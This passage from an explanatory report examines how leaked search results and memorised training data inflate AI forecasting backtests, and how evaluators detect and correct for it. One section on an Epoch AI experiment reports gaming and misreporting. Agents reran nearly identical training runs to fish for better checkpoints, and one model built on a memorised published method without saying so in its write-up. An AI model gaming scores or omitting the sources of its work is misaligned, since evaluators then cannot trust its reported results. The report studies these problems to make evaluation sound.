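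Evaluators can check for such pages by looking at the dates printed on them, but those dates may be wrong. One question asked whether another country would join NATO before 2024. The search returned a page with a "last updated" date in 2020, but its text mentioned Finland joining in 2023. A second filter based on the printed date would also have let this page through.

The fourth kind of leak comes from what a page leaves out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline lists no war, so a reader can infer that the answer is no. El Lahib and colleagues never scored such a page above 3, because an omission is weaker evidence than a statement.

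### Old pages in a new order

Even a page that has not changed since the cutoff can leak information by appearing high in search results, because a forecaster can learn from the ranking which facts will turn out to matter. Search engines rank pages from 2019 with today's software, which developers have built and tuned on later data. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got prominent results about US politics, including an article on how the Electoral College works. The date had no strong link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018 prominently displayed results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

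The evidence for the ranking effect is weaker than the evidence for updated pages, because nobody can rerun the 2018 search engine to see what it would have returned. Paleka and colleagues present the effect as a strong hypothesis. In their one comparison, a search for "October 7" limited to pages dated before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the Hamas attack on Israel came in 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit returned ordinary material about the date and didn't even mention the Battle of Waterloo. A few searches can show that the problem is plausible, but not how common it is or how much the leaked information helps a forecaster.

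Removing pages with later information does not correct the order of the pages that remain. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes an unusually strict filter, which discards any page with a date after the cutoff in its title, address or summary. If a date is ambiguous, such as 5/6/2026, the filter discards the page if either reading falls after the cutoff. The paper notes that even this filter cannot recreate the ranking of an earlier search engine. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word counts or with an older language model, but expect that this may make the search much worse. An evaluator can also record search results while the questions are still open.

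### How much the leaks improve a score

A leak inflates a score only if the forecaster uses it. El Lahib and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b, the same model that had graded the pages. It forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that had opened in 2025, after its training cutoff. They gave it different groups of the pages from Google:

| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
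|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Clean pages only | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Grades 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Grades 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Grade 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The clean pages made almost no difference to the error, while about five strongly leaking pages cut it by more than half. Even with pages that contained the answer, the mean error was well above zero, but the median was much lower, which suggests that the model got most questions nearly right and a few badly wrong. El Lahib and colleagues think the grade 3 pages helped by confirming the direct answers, so the model was less likely to be misled by a single passage.

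The gap between 0.242 and 0.108 doesn't measure the average inflation of a typical benchmark. All 93 questions were chosen because at least one of their pages gave the answer, whereas 59% of the questions in the Google audit had no such page. The same model acted as judge and forecaster, so if it misread a page the same way both times, the mistake would look like a leak that had influenced the forecast. The forecaster also received the leaking pages without the clean ones. In an ordinary backtest, a few leaks would be mixed in with dozens of clean pages, and the forecaster might overlook them or give them less weight.

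Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, avoided the first of these limits. In September 2026 they chose 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, all due to close within 14 days, and recorded what four commercial search services returned for them. After the questions settled, they reran the queries with date filters. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results all but stated the outcome. This is better evidence that date filters can fail across a whole benchmark, because the questions weren't chosen for their leaks. But one query in each set targeted the source that would settle the question, which made it especially likely to find the answer once it existed.

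Ma and colleagues compared a date filter alone with a date filter followed by a second model that removed suspicious content. Four models answered the same 300 questions under both conditions, using the same stored search results. They scored 12.65 to 16.35 points higher with the date filter alone, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better. The best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark were only 11.0 points apart, so the filter affected scores more than the model did. Ma and colleagues point out that leakage doesn't account for all of the difference. The second filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results and removed some legitimate content, such as schedules of future events.

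The main evidence that leaks had little effect comes from Alur and colleagues, who estimate that about 1.65% of their system's search results leaked. Their system had a Brier score of 0.1159 on ForecastBench, a public benchmark. The score rose only to 0.1161 when they removed every response that a checking model had flagged, and to 0.1166 when they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags. They conclude that leaks did not materially affect the result. This is good evidence about the leaks that the checking model could find, but the model missed 9 of 25 real leaks in a hand-checked sample of 502 results, and neither calculation corrects for missed leaks.

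The same report shows how much the effect of leaks can depend on the forecasting model. On a second benchmark of 1,610 market questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076, ahead of the next best model at 0.1195. Alur and colleagues called the result a "mirage" after finding that about 17% of the model's news queries had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the benchmark. It had also exploited the leaks more effectively than any other model they tried. El Lahib and colleagues used this model too, so other forecasters might gain less from the same pages. An audit of one model's searches can't establish that another model's score on the same benchmark is free of leaks.

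Two careful backtests reduced leakage to similar rates but did not eliminate it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) combined a date filter with a model that screened the results, date limits on data tools, and a block on the websites that settle the questions. A second model still flagged later information in 1.5% of the remaining results. Ma and colleagues found 1.37% after their two filters, and people confirmed every case. These rates are per search result, and a forecaster reads many results per question. If it reads twenty, and each has an independent 1.5% chance of leaking, it will see at least one leak on about 26% of questions. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that figure, and many leaks won't contain the answer.

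Paleka and colleagues point out that stricter filtering can also make a test easier than the real task. Suppose an article wrongly predicted before an election that the incumbent would win, and the newspaper later added the result. A filter that discards the updated article also removes the mistaken prediction. A forecaster at the time would have had to decide whether to believe that prediction.

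## Experiments and estimates of what models remember

Even a perfect filter on search results would not remove what the model remembers from training. Few questions come after the newest models' training cutoffs, so some researchers have tried to use older questions by telling the model to ignore what it remembers. Others have tried to estimate how much memory improves a score so that they can subtract that improvement.

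### Telling a model to forget

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. The 201 older questions had resolved before April 2024, the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model's training data could have included the answers. The 276 newer questions resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so no model's training data could have included the answers. The models answered both groups with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

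The average Brier score was 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, apparently in the runs without the instruction. Adding the instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, 91% on business questions and 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavy press coverage makes the outcomes of elections and wars harder to suppress.

Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. With the instruction, their remaining gap averaged 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other six. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Yet an automated check of the written reasoning found no reference to later facts in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the others'. In a sample of 36, the check agreed with human readers 94% of the time.

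Such a check can't always separate foresight from memory. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, a Gemini model reasoned from past wars to a rough figure of 10–20%, then answered 4%. There was no ceasefire. The model may have had a good reason to go lower, or it may have remembered the outcome, and a reader can't tell which. Other answers showed clearer signs of memory. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification votes.

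Li and colleagues treat a gap of zero as success, which is slightly too strict. A model with no information from after January 2023 would forecast the older questions from at most fifteen months away and the newer ones from at least two years away, so it should do somewhat worse on the newer ones. Human forecasters on Metaculus did about equally well on both groups (0.232 and 0.243), but they made those forecasts within two weeks of each question opening, not in January 2023. Some of the remaining gap could therefore come from the longer forecasting distance rather than from leaked outcomes.

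Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, avoided this difficulty by asking for facts that nobody could forecast from background knowledge, such as the exact date on which the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground. They first checked that a model knew the date, then told it to answer as if the event were still a week, a month or a year away. They counted any correct date as a leak. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all old models now, often broke the restriction, and did so more often when the pretended date was close to the event. But the question itself reveals that the shipwreck happened, so the test measures whether a model will go along with an odd pretence more than whether memory quietly shifts its forecasts.

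### Fresh knowledge can look like memory

A common check for contamination compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, the auditor concludes that it learned the outcomes in training. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that *recency*, a legitimate advantage that fades with distance from the cutoff, can also produce better scores on earlier questions. For example, training data that end in December include the state of politics that month, which helps the model forecast January better than August.

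Zhang and Stadie tried the check, which compares a model's performance before and after its training cutoff, on outcomes the models could not have remembered. Five leading models answered ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how far its Brier score beat the human crowd's in each. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061. An auditor who mistook the dividing date for the training cutoff would have reported contamination in all four.

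This demonstration depends on the developers' stated cutoffs being right. Zhang and Stadie found that all five gaps collapsed when they scored the models over one common period, which they take as support for the stated dates. The collapse could also mean that some of the original gaps came from a changing mix of questions and that recency explains less of them. Either way, the lesson for an auditor is that the check can raise an alarm when models remember no outcomes.

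They also prove that no quantity of scores can settle the matter. Let g be the number of days from the training cutoff to a question's resolution, negative for questions that resolved before it. Let m(g) be the average error that the evaluator observes, m₀(g) the error the model would make with legitimate knowledge only, and L(g) the improvement from memory. Then

m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g).

After the cutoff, L is zero, so the observed error equals the honest error. Before the cutoff, the evaluator sees only the honest error minus L and knows neither value. Suppose the average Brier score is 0.10 before the cutoff and 0.20 after. The honest error may have been 0.20 throughout, with memory removing half of it before the cutoff, or it may have been 0.10 before the cutoff because the model knew that period better, with memory contributing nothing. Both explanations fit the same scores. Asking ten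 times as many questions would measure the 0.10 more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

Equal scores before and after the cutoff also don't rule out an effect from memory. If the average error is 0.20 in both periods, the error before the cutoff could still have been 0.25 without memory of the outcomes.

Without further assumptions, the inflation in the first example could be anything from 0 to 0.90. The upper end is absurd because it requires an honest model that is certain and wrong every time. If an evaluator assumes only that the honest model would do no worse than answering 50% to everything, its error is at most 0.25 and the inflation at most 0.15. This mild assumption narrows the range a good deal, but the range still includes 0, so it can't show whether the model remembers the outcomes.

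### How far a comparison of two models helps

Li and colleagues anticipated a related objection, that their newer questions might simply be harder, so they compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, with training data up to about the end of that quarter, had a Brier score of 0.136, better than the 0.204 of GPT-5.1, with data up to September 2024. On questions that came after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at 0.23 against 0.21.

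The comparison rules out harder questions as an explanation and makes a difference in general skill an unlikely one, but it does not rule out more recent training data. Li and colleagues say that both models' training cutoffs were one to three months from the resolution dates, but DeepSeek's came after those dates and GPT-5.1's came before. DeepSeek's data covered the polls and negotiations of October and November as well as most of the outcomes, and GPT-5.1's covered neither. The difference of 0.068 therefore reflects both remembered results and more recent background information.

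The instruction excluded everything after January 2023, including both the news from autumn 2024 and the outcomes. The main claim was that the instruction failed, which is true if DeepSeek used either. But 0.068 is not an estimate of how much remembering the outcomes helped, so an evaluator could not use it to correct a score.

Their quarterly scores are more informative on that point. GPT-5.1's error rose by about 0.13 around September 2024 and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 around January 2025, so each model got worse at its own cutoff. Error should rise gradually at those dates if background knowledge is fading, and jump if memory of outcomes is lost. However, three-month averages can make a steep, gradual rise look like a jump.

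### What a partial memory is worth

A model need not recall an outcome clearly for its score to improve. Zhang and Stadie assume that memory pulls the honest forecast, p, some fraction w of the way towards the outcome, Y:

P = (1 − w)p + wY.

Subtracting Y from both sides gives P − Y = (1 − w)(p − Y). If b0 = (p − Y)² is the honest squared error, the new squared error is (1 − w)²b0, and memory has saved

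b0 − (1 − w)²b0 = b0·w(2 − w).

Take an honest forecast of 0.4 for an event that happens, which has a squared error of 0.36.

| Pull towards the outcome (w) | Forecast | Squared error | Share of the gain from full memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Because the Brier score squares the error, the first part of a forecast's shift toward the remembered outcome improves the score most. A forecast of 0.7 looks like ordinary, moderately confident judgement, but it already gets three quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would give.

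Because of the other factor, b0, memory improves scores mainly when the outcome was a surprise. Perfect recall of an event that happened improves the score by only 0.01 if the model would have given the event 90% without remembering it, but by 0.81 if it would have given 10%. Two backtests in which a model remembers the same share of outcomes can therefore have very different inflation, so an average contamination rate is a poor guide to the inflation in either backtest.

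The formula leaves out misleading memories. A model's training data might include dozens of articles that confidently predicted the wrong winner and none that reported the result, in which case its memory would make the forecast worse.

### A jump at the cutoff, or a control model

Since scores alone are not enough, Zhang and Stadie offer two estimators that use outside information. One measures the jump in error at a known training cutoff, a method statisticians call regression discontinuity. Suppose the model's error rises gradually to 0.15 for questions that resolved just before the cutoff, then starts at 0.19 for those that resolved just after. The difference, 0.04, is an estimate of how much memory reduced the error at that date.

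The method assumes that a model's error without memory of the outcomes would change smoothly through the cutoff, so only memory can produce a jump. A sudden change in the kind of question could break that assumption. The jump can also understate the effect of memory. Some outcomes are practically certain before they become official, so the training data can reveal them even when the official date falls after the cutoff. Others happen so soon before the cutoff that little text about them has reached the training data. The estimate applies only near the cutoff. Extending it to events from years earlier means guessing how error without memory would have changed over that time, and Zhang and Stadie found that their data on programming problems did not support such a guess.

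The other estimator, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the audited model's error with the change in the error of a control model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the audited model's error is 0.10 higher on questions from after its cutoff than on those from before, and the control's error is 0.06 higher. Memory can't explain the control's rise, so the estimated inflation is the remaining 0.04. Adding it to a measured Brier score of 0.12 gives an adjusted score of 0.16.

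The control may be a weaker forecaster overall, because a constant difference in skill cancels out. But its performance must change with a question's date in the same way the audited model's would without leaked outcomes. This is hard to arrange, since a control that has seen none of the outcomes normally has an earlier cutoff, so its background knowledge is staler for every question. An old, weak model may do about equally badly on questions from every date. Subtracting its scores would then leave the effect of the audited model's more recent background knowledge in the estimate, where it would be mistaken for memory of the outcomes.

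### Planting memories to test the estimators

To test the estimators, Zhang and Stadie trained two models and controlled which outcomes appeared in the training text. They started with two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, and continued training both on the same 95 million tokens (small pieces of text), including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy was trained on documents that stated the outcomes, and the other on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so that it got the same background without the answers. For each question, they randomly chose whether the first copy would be trained on 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

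The first copy's Brier advantage rose with every increase in the number of documents. It was indistinguishable from zero for questions with no documents, about 0.01 with one, 0.04 with sixteen and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the advantage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, roughly as the formula predicts. The formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model's forecasts moved less towards the answer.

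The jump estimator gave 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. It found no significant jump at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. It therefore detected the planted memory and dated it correctly, but overestimated its size. The true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question, so subtracting 0.052 from this model's apparent advantage would have removed more than twice the actual inflation. Part of the excess came from the planted documents. The answer was no in 83% of them, so the model had learned to lean towards no, which did little harm to its scores on the planted questions but worsened them on later ones. The jump combined the benefit before the cutoff with the damage after it.

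The simple before-and-after check separated the two copies as well as the jump estimator did, giving 0.053 for the copy with the outcomes and 0.001 for the copy without. The experiment shows that the jump estimator can find real memories, but it does not show that it outperforms the simple check, because it does not reproduce the situation in which that check raises a false alarm.

### Results on leading models

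Zhang and Stadie also tested models when it was not known what they remembered, and most of the tests found nothing. They looked for jumps in the forecasts of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. No model had a significant jump at its own cutoff. In a separate analysis, five models looked contaminated on the simple check, but none had a significantly positive estimate with GPT-5 as the control. Replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the estimate for the main model, Qwen3.5-35B, to 0.055, as expected when the control is too weak.

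The models may have remembered some outcomes despite these results. The smallest inflation the tests could reliably detect ranged from about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. In the planted experiment, sixteen documents per question produced an inflation of only 0.04, so real memories of that strength could easily have gone unnoticed. Qwen3.5-35B was also harder to test because its developer gives only a year for the cutoff. The model may have seen outcomes on both sides of the date Zhang and Stadie used, and equal memory on both sides would have cancelled out.

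They did find one signature, in GPT-5.5. They compared its backtested forecasts with forecasts that two related models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, had made before the events. At GPT-5.5's cutoff of December 2025, its advantage over them dropped by 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). The advantage changed by up to 0.048 at dates without a cutoff, so the drop exceeds the noise, but not by much. Only 60 questions fell before the cutoff. Compared with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, the drop at the same date was 0.034 and not statistically significant, but those two models' training data ran to January 2026, so they may have remembered some of the same outcomes.

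The method worked better on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that dates each problem by the contest in which it first appeared and reports the share each model solves on the first try. GPT-4o's relative success rate fell by 9 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any of the other dates tested. Researchers had already documented contamination in that period, so the estimator detected memorization where it was most likely.

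### Asking for the outcome and nothing else

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure memory separately for each question. They give a model a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model may also answer "unknown". Just before it answers, they record the probability it gives to each of the three words. The sum for "up" and "down" measures how strongly the model commits to having an answer. The prompt contains no news, so any real knowledge of the direction must come from training.

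In July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Given only the company and the date, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". A backtest that shows the model the loan announcement and asks whether it is good news would count "up" as a successful forecast, even though the model gives the same answer without the announcement.

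Gao and colleagues then tested whether the model's forecasts are better when its recall is stronger. They had the model rate 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, all within its training period, as good, neutral or bad for the company's shares. When the model had no recall of the day, each one-step increase in rating was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher. With complete recall, the increase was 0.30 percentage points. The difference has a t-statistic of 3.64, well above the usual significance threshold of about 2.

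Something other than memory could explain that pattern. Newspapers write most about days with dramatic price moves, so models remember those days best, but a headline's direction may also matter more on those days. A forecaster with no memory might therefore show some of the same improvement. A second result is harder to explain without memory. When asked the bare question, with no headline, the model had only its training to go on, yet its answers predicted the direction of returns on the days with above-median recall. They had no detectable relation to returns on the other days.

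Llama's training data end in December 2023, and its recall fell to practically nothing for dates in 2024. The link between recall and accuracy was also no longer significant (t = 1.06), but this adds little because there was almost no recall left to compare. A rating one step higher went with a 0.44-point higher return in 2024, compared with an average of 0.21 in the earlier years. The simple before-and-after check would therefore have found better performance after the cutoff and no sign of leakage, although the model's recall had predicted returns throughout the earlier period.

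The test detects whether memory affects forecasts, but does not estimate how much memory inflates the backtest's overall results. It also requires access to the model's word probabilities, and it suits outcomes that a single word can express. The effect was weaker (t = 2.01) when Gao and colleagues used transcripts of earnings calls to forecast investment spending, which the press covers far less than share prices. Over 96% of those cases showed little recall.

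### Models trained only on dated text

The most direct solution is to use a model trained only on text from up to the information cutoff. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve such models in *DATEDGPT*, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens.

Yan and colleagues sorted web pages by the date on which a crawler had copied them. A page copied in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it can't contain news from 2016. This avoids the main weakness of date-filtered search, which returns the page as it is now. The models also needed example questions and answers to learn to follow instructions, and a modern model writing these without restrictions could include later knowledge. The researchers therefore allowed each example to contain only words from a source document of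 the right year, plus a list of connecting words. Modern models still chose which documents to use and what to ask about them, so later events may have slightly influenced the selection.

Yan and colleagues tested the models on 61,290 stock headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean version, the previous year's model rated each year's headlines. In the contaminated version, the 2024 model rated all of them. They then simulated buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news. The annual Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return by its variability, was 3.20 in the clean version and 3.65 in the contaminated one. Access to later data therefore raised the ratio by about 14%.

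They also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). This measures how strongly returns followed the difference between the two models' ratings, not how much more the contaminated ratings earned. In the direct comparison, the return associated with a typical change in rating rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points.

Some of the improvement may come from better training text in later years, since the 2024 model also did somewhat better on general language tests than the 2013 one. Yan and colleagues consider this unlikely because the uncontaminated versions of PIT, a similar but larger family of models, performed steadily after 2014. Contamination also raised PIT's Sharpe ratio, though by less, from 3.37 to 3.52. A third family, ChronoGPT, showed no significant premium, but it could barely predict returns.

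Dated models can show how much memory helps models like them, but not how well a leading model would have forecast without its memory, because nobody can remove the later text from a model after training. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, try to imitate the removal. They train one small model on the material to forget and another on material to keep. As the large model writes, they adjust its score for each possible next word by the difference between the small models' scores, so words that score highly only in the first small model become less likely. This sharply reduced how often Google's Gemma 3 named company takeovers that it had memorised. However, the experiment measured only whether the model named deals that the researchers had identified beforehand, and the ceasefire forecast shows that a memory can influence a probability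 without being named.

### Checking the reasons claim by claim

Another approach is to check the model's stated reasons for leaks. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split each written justification into single factual claims and look up when each claim first became public. A claim counts as leaked if that date is after the information cutoff. They weight each leaked claim by how much it affected the forecast, since a leaked detail that changes nothing does little harm.

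The weights are *Shapley values* from game theory. To compute them, the evaluator reruns the forecast with different subsets of the claims visible and averages how much each claim adds. Suppose claim A alone improves the prediction score by 0.2, claim B alone by 0.1, and both together by 0.4. A adds 0.2 if it is added first and 0.3 if it is added second, so its value is 0.25. B adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is 0.15. If only B leaked, the leaked share of the reasoning is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%. With twenty claims there are over a million subsets, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the values from a sample.

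They applied this to 1,942 questions that had resolved before the training cutoffs of three models, and to 827 that resolved afterwards. They told the models to respect the date and gave them no access to search. For Qwen3.5-35B, the leaked share was 5.2% on the older questions and 0.6% on the newer ones. Since the model can't have known the newer outcomes, the 0.6% measures false alarms, which were mostly invented facts with later dates. The shares were 2.7% and 0.5% for Kimi-K2.5, and 1.0% and 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.

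The difference between the groups shows that the method responds to real leaks. The low totals are less reassuring, because the method checks only what a model writes down. In the ceasefire example, every stated claim concerned earlier wars and would pass. A model that remembers the outcome can also select true facts from before the cutoff that point towards it.

The same limit applies to TimeSPEC, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose. It drafts a forecast, discards claims that fail the date check, searches for replacements, and produces a final forecast from the claims that passed. For Qwen3.5-35B with search, TimeSPEC cut the leaked share from 13.1% to 1.8%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. Zhang and colleagues say that unchecked knowledge can't influence the final answer, because the last prompt contains only the question and the approved claims. But a language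 model still has to turn those claims into a probability, and what it remembers is stored in its parameters, so that memory could still affect the forecast.

### An invention that newer models already knew

An AI model asked to invent something may also recall a published answer instead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their work with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had not seen the paper describing that method. Each received 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access.

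After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better result by chance, which Fable 5 described as fishing for better checkpoints (saved versions of the model). This is another way to benefit from choosing when to score, and Epoch AI excluded those gains.

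Before the researchers finished writing up the experiment, the two companies released newer models whose training data probably included the original paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score. Its write-up did not mention the human method, but the agent had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation and built its solution on a partial version of the method. Owen and Bye think memory accounts for most of its score. Fable 5.1 also tried to build the known method, but abandoned it after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original paper's result, so the method was still hard to implement for a model that knew the idea.

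Scores on the same task rose from one generation of models to the next, but the newer models also had more recent training data. Without the agents' working records, a reader might have concluded that the newer models were better inventors. Unlike a forecasting question, a research problem has no resolution date to mark when the answer becomes public. The evaluator therefore has to compare the date of the published solution with each new model's training cutoff, and replace the problem once the solution is older than the cutoff.

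## Markets, live tournaments and replays

The simplest way to ensure that forecasters are not remembering an outcome is to collect their forecasts before it occurs. Prediction markets collect forecasts continuously and record the price at every moment. However, trading usually continues after the result is known, so an evaluator who uses too late a price credits traders with predicting what they already knew.

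### Two ways to read a market price

An *event-time reading* takes the price at a set point before the event, such as the evening before an election, while a *resolution-time reading* takes it at a set point before the platform settles the contract. Contracts on the Iowa Electronic Markets, the exchange used in much of the early research, settled almost immediately after an election, so the two readings hardly differed.

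On today's platforms, markets settle some time after the outcome is known. According to its documentation, Polymarket settles 24 to 48 hours after the outcome becomes definite, and Kalshi typically takes 3 to 12 hours. Contracts that depend on a court ruling or an official certification can stay open longer. Some researchers still use prices from the time of resolution. For example, Clinton and Huang's 2025 comparison of markets on the 2024 presidential election uses the last price before settlement.

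Across 23,776 resolved political markets on the two platforms, the mean calibration error was 0.013 for prices before the outcomes were known and 0.006 for the last price before settlement. Most of that improvement comes from prices moving close to 0 or 1 once traders know the outcome. The effect on the Brier score is probably larger, because that score also counts the uncertainty that later information removes.

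The earlier reading may also include some prices from after the outcome. For elections, it was the price at midnight UTC at the start of election day, which is the previous evening in the United States. Court rulings and policy announcements have no such fixed date, so the reading came 24 hours before trading closed on Polymarket and 12 hours before on Kalshi, to allow for the typical delay between the outcome and the close. If trading continued for two days after a ruling, the reading would still come after the outcome.

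Comparisons between platforms can also be distorted when one takes longer than another to settle a market after the result. Suppose two markets price the eventual winner of an election at 0.72 and 0.68 on election eve. The first settles 36 hours after the result and the second 8 hours after. If both are scored on their prices one day before settlement, the first is scored 12 hours after the result, when its price might be 0.95, and the second 16 hours before the result, when its price might still be 0.68.

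| Reading | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| Election eve | Price 0.72, Brier score 0.0784 | Price 0.68, Brier score 0.1024 |
| One day before settlement | Price 0.95, Brier score 0.0025 | Price 0.68, Brier score 0.1024 |

On election eve, the second market's error is about 1.3 times the first's. One day before each market settles, it is 41 times the first's, although neither market has forecast any better. If the two delays were swapped, the market at 0.68 would have the late price and appear to be the better forecaster. Reading both prices at the same moment avoids the problem.

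### People and AI on ForecastBench

Organisers of AI forecasting competitions face a similar choice about when forecasts are due. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, the benchmark that Alur and colleagues used. The original paper, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), describes a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Some are "market" questions from sites such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. The others are "dataset" questions, which software generates from databases of economic figures, share prices and armed conflicts, as Epoch AI explains. The two groups count equally towards the overall score.

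Each ForecastBench round has a submission deadline. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) compared several agents on 229 resolved ForecastBench questions and excluded every forecast completed after the deadline, because an agent with a search tool could have found the outcome by then. Enforcing the deadline is therefore a form of fixed-horizon scoring.

ForecastBench reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B) for an average Brier score B. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50. ForecastBench also adjusts the published figures for difficulty, because entrants who join at different times answer different questions.

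The leaderboard's rankings also change as questions resolve. Questions have horizons from one week to ten years, and most of those resolved so far are short-range, particularly dataset questions. In March 2026, a preliminary leaderboard covering only dataset questions showed four Google DeepMind models above the median superforecaster. By April, only one was still above it, because more questions had resolved.

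ForecastBench's superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions once, in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer different questions about later events. Good Judgment argues in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that comparing the two is therefore partly an extrapolation. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a stake in the answer. Adjusting for difficulty can correct for a round that was harder for everyone, but it is much less clear that it can correct for one that was harder for people than for machines, because the people never answered the later rounds.

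Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 exercise underestimated what people can do. The superforecasters answered many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams, although earlier research had found that teamwork improved their forecasts. AI developers have since learned where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them. Both points suggest that the published comparison favours AI, though by an unknown amount. Slides from ForecastBench (2025) describe periodic surveys of superforecasters. A new survey with the same questions and deadline as the AI systems had would largely answer the main objection.

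The published index is also unreliable for comparing scores from different dates. The superforecasters' difficulty-adjusted score has not changed since July 2024, but their index fell by 4.7 points within four months because the reference value used for rescaling changed. Two index values are comparable only if they are taken from the leaderboard on the same day.

An AI system can also copy the market price. FRI found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The resulting score measures the traders' foresight more than the model's, though this isn't look-ahead contamination, because the price was available before the deadline. In one analysis of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

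The human lead has nevertheless shrunk. In April 2026 the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. In July FRI announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). A one-sided test of whether Cassi, one of the leading systems, was more accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is consistent with equal accuracy but does not establish it.

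Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that FRI still hasn't dealt with copying and that some market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, are easy to answer from databases. The reply gives a reason to doubt that the benchmark measures whether people are still ahead on the less predictable political questions that Good Judgment's clients ask, but it doesn't show that they are.

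### People and AI on FutureEval

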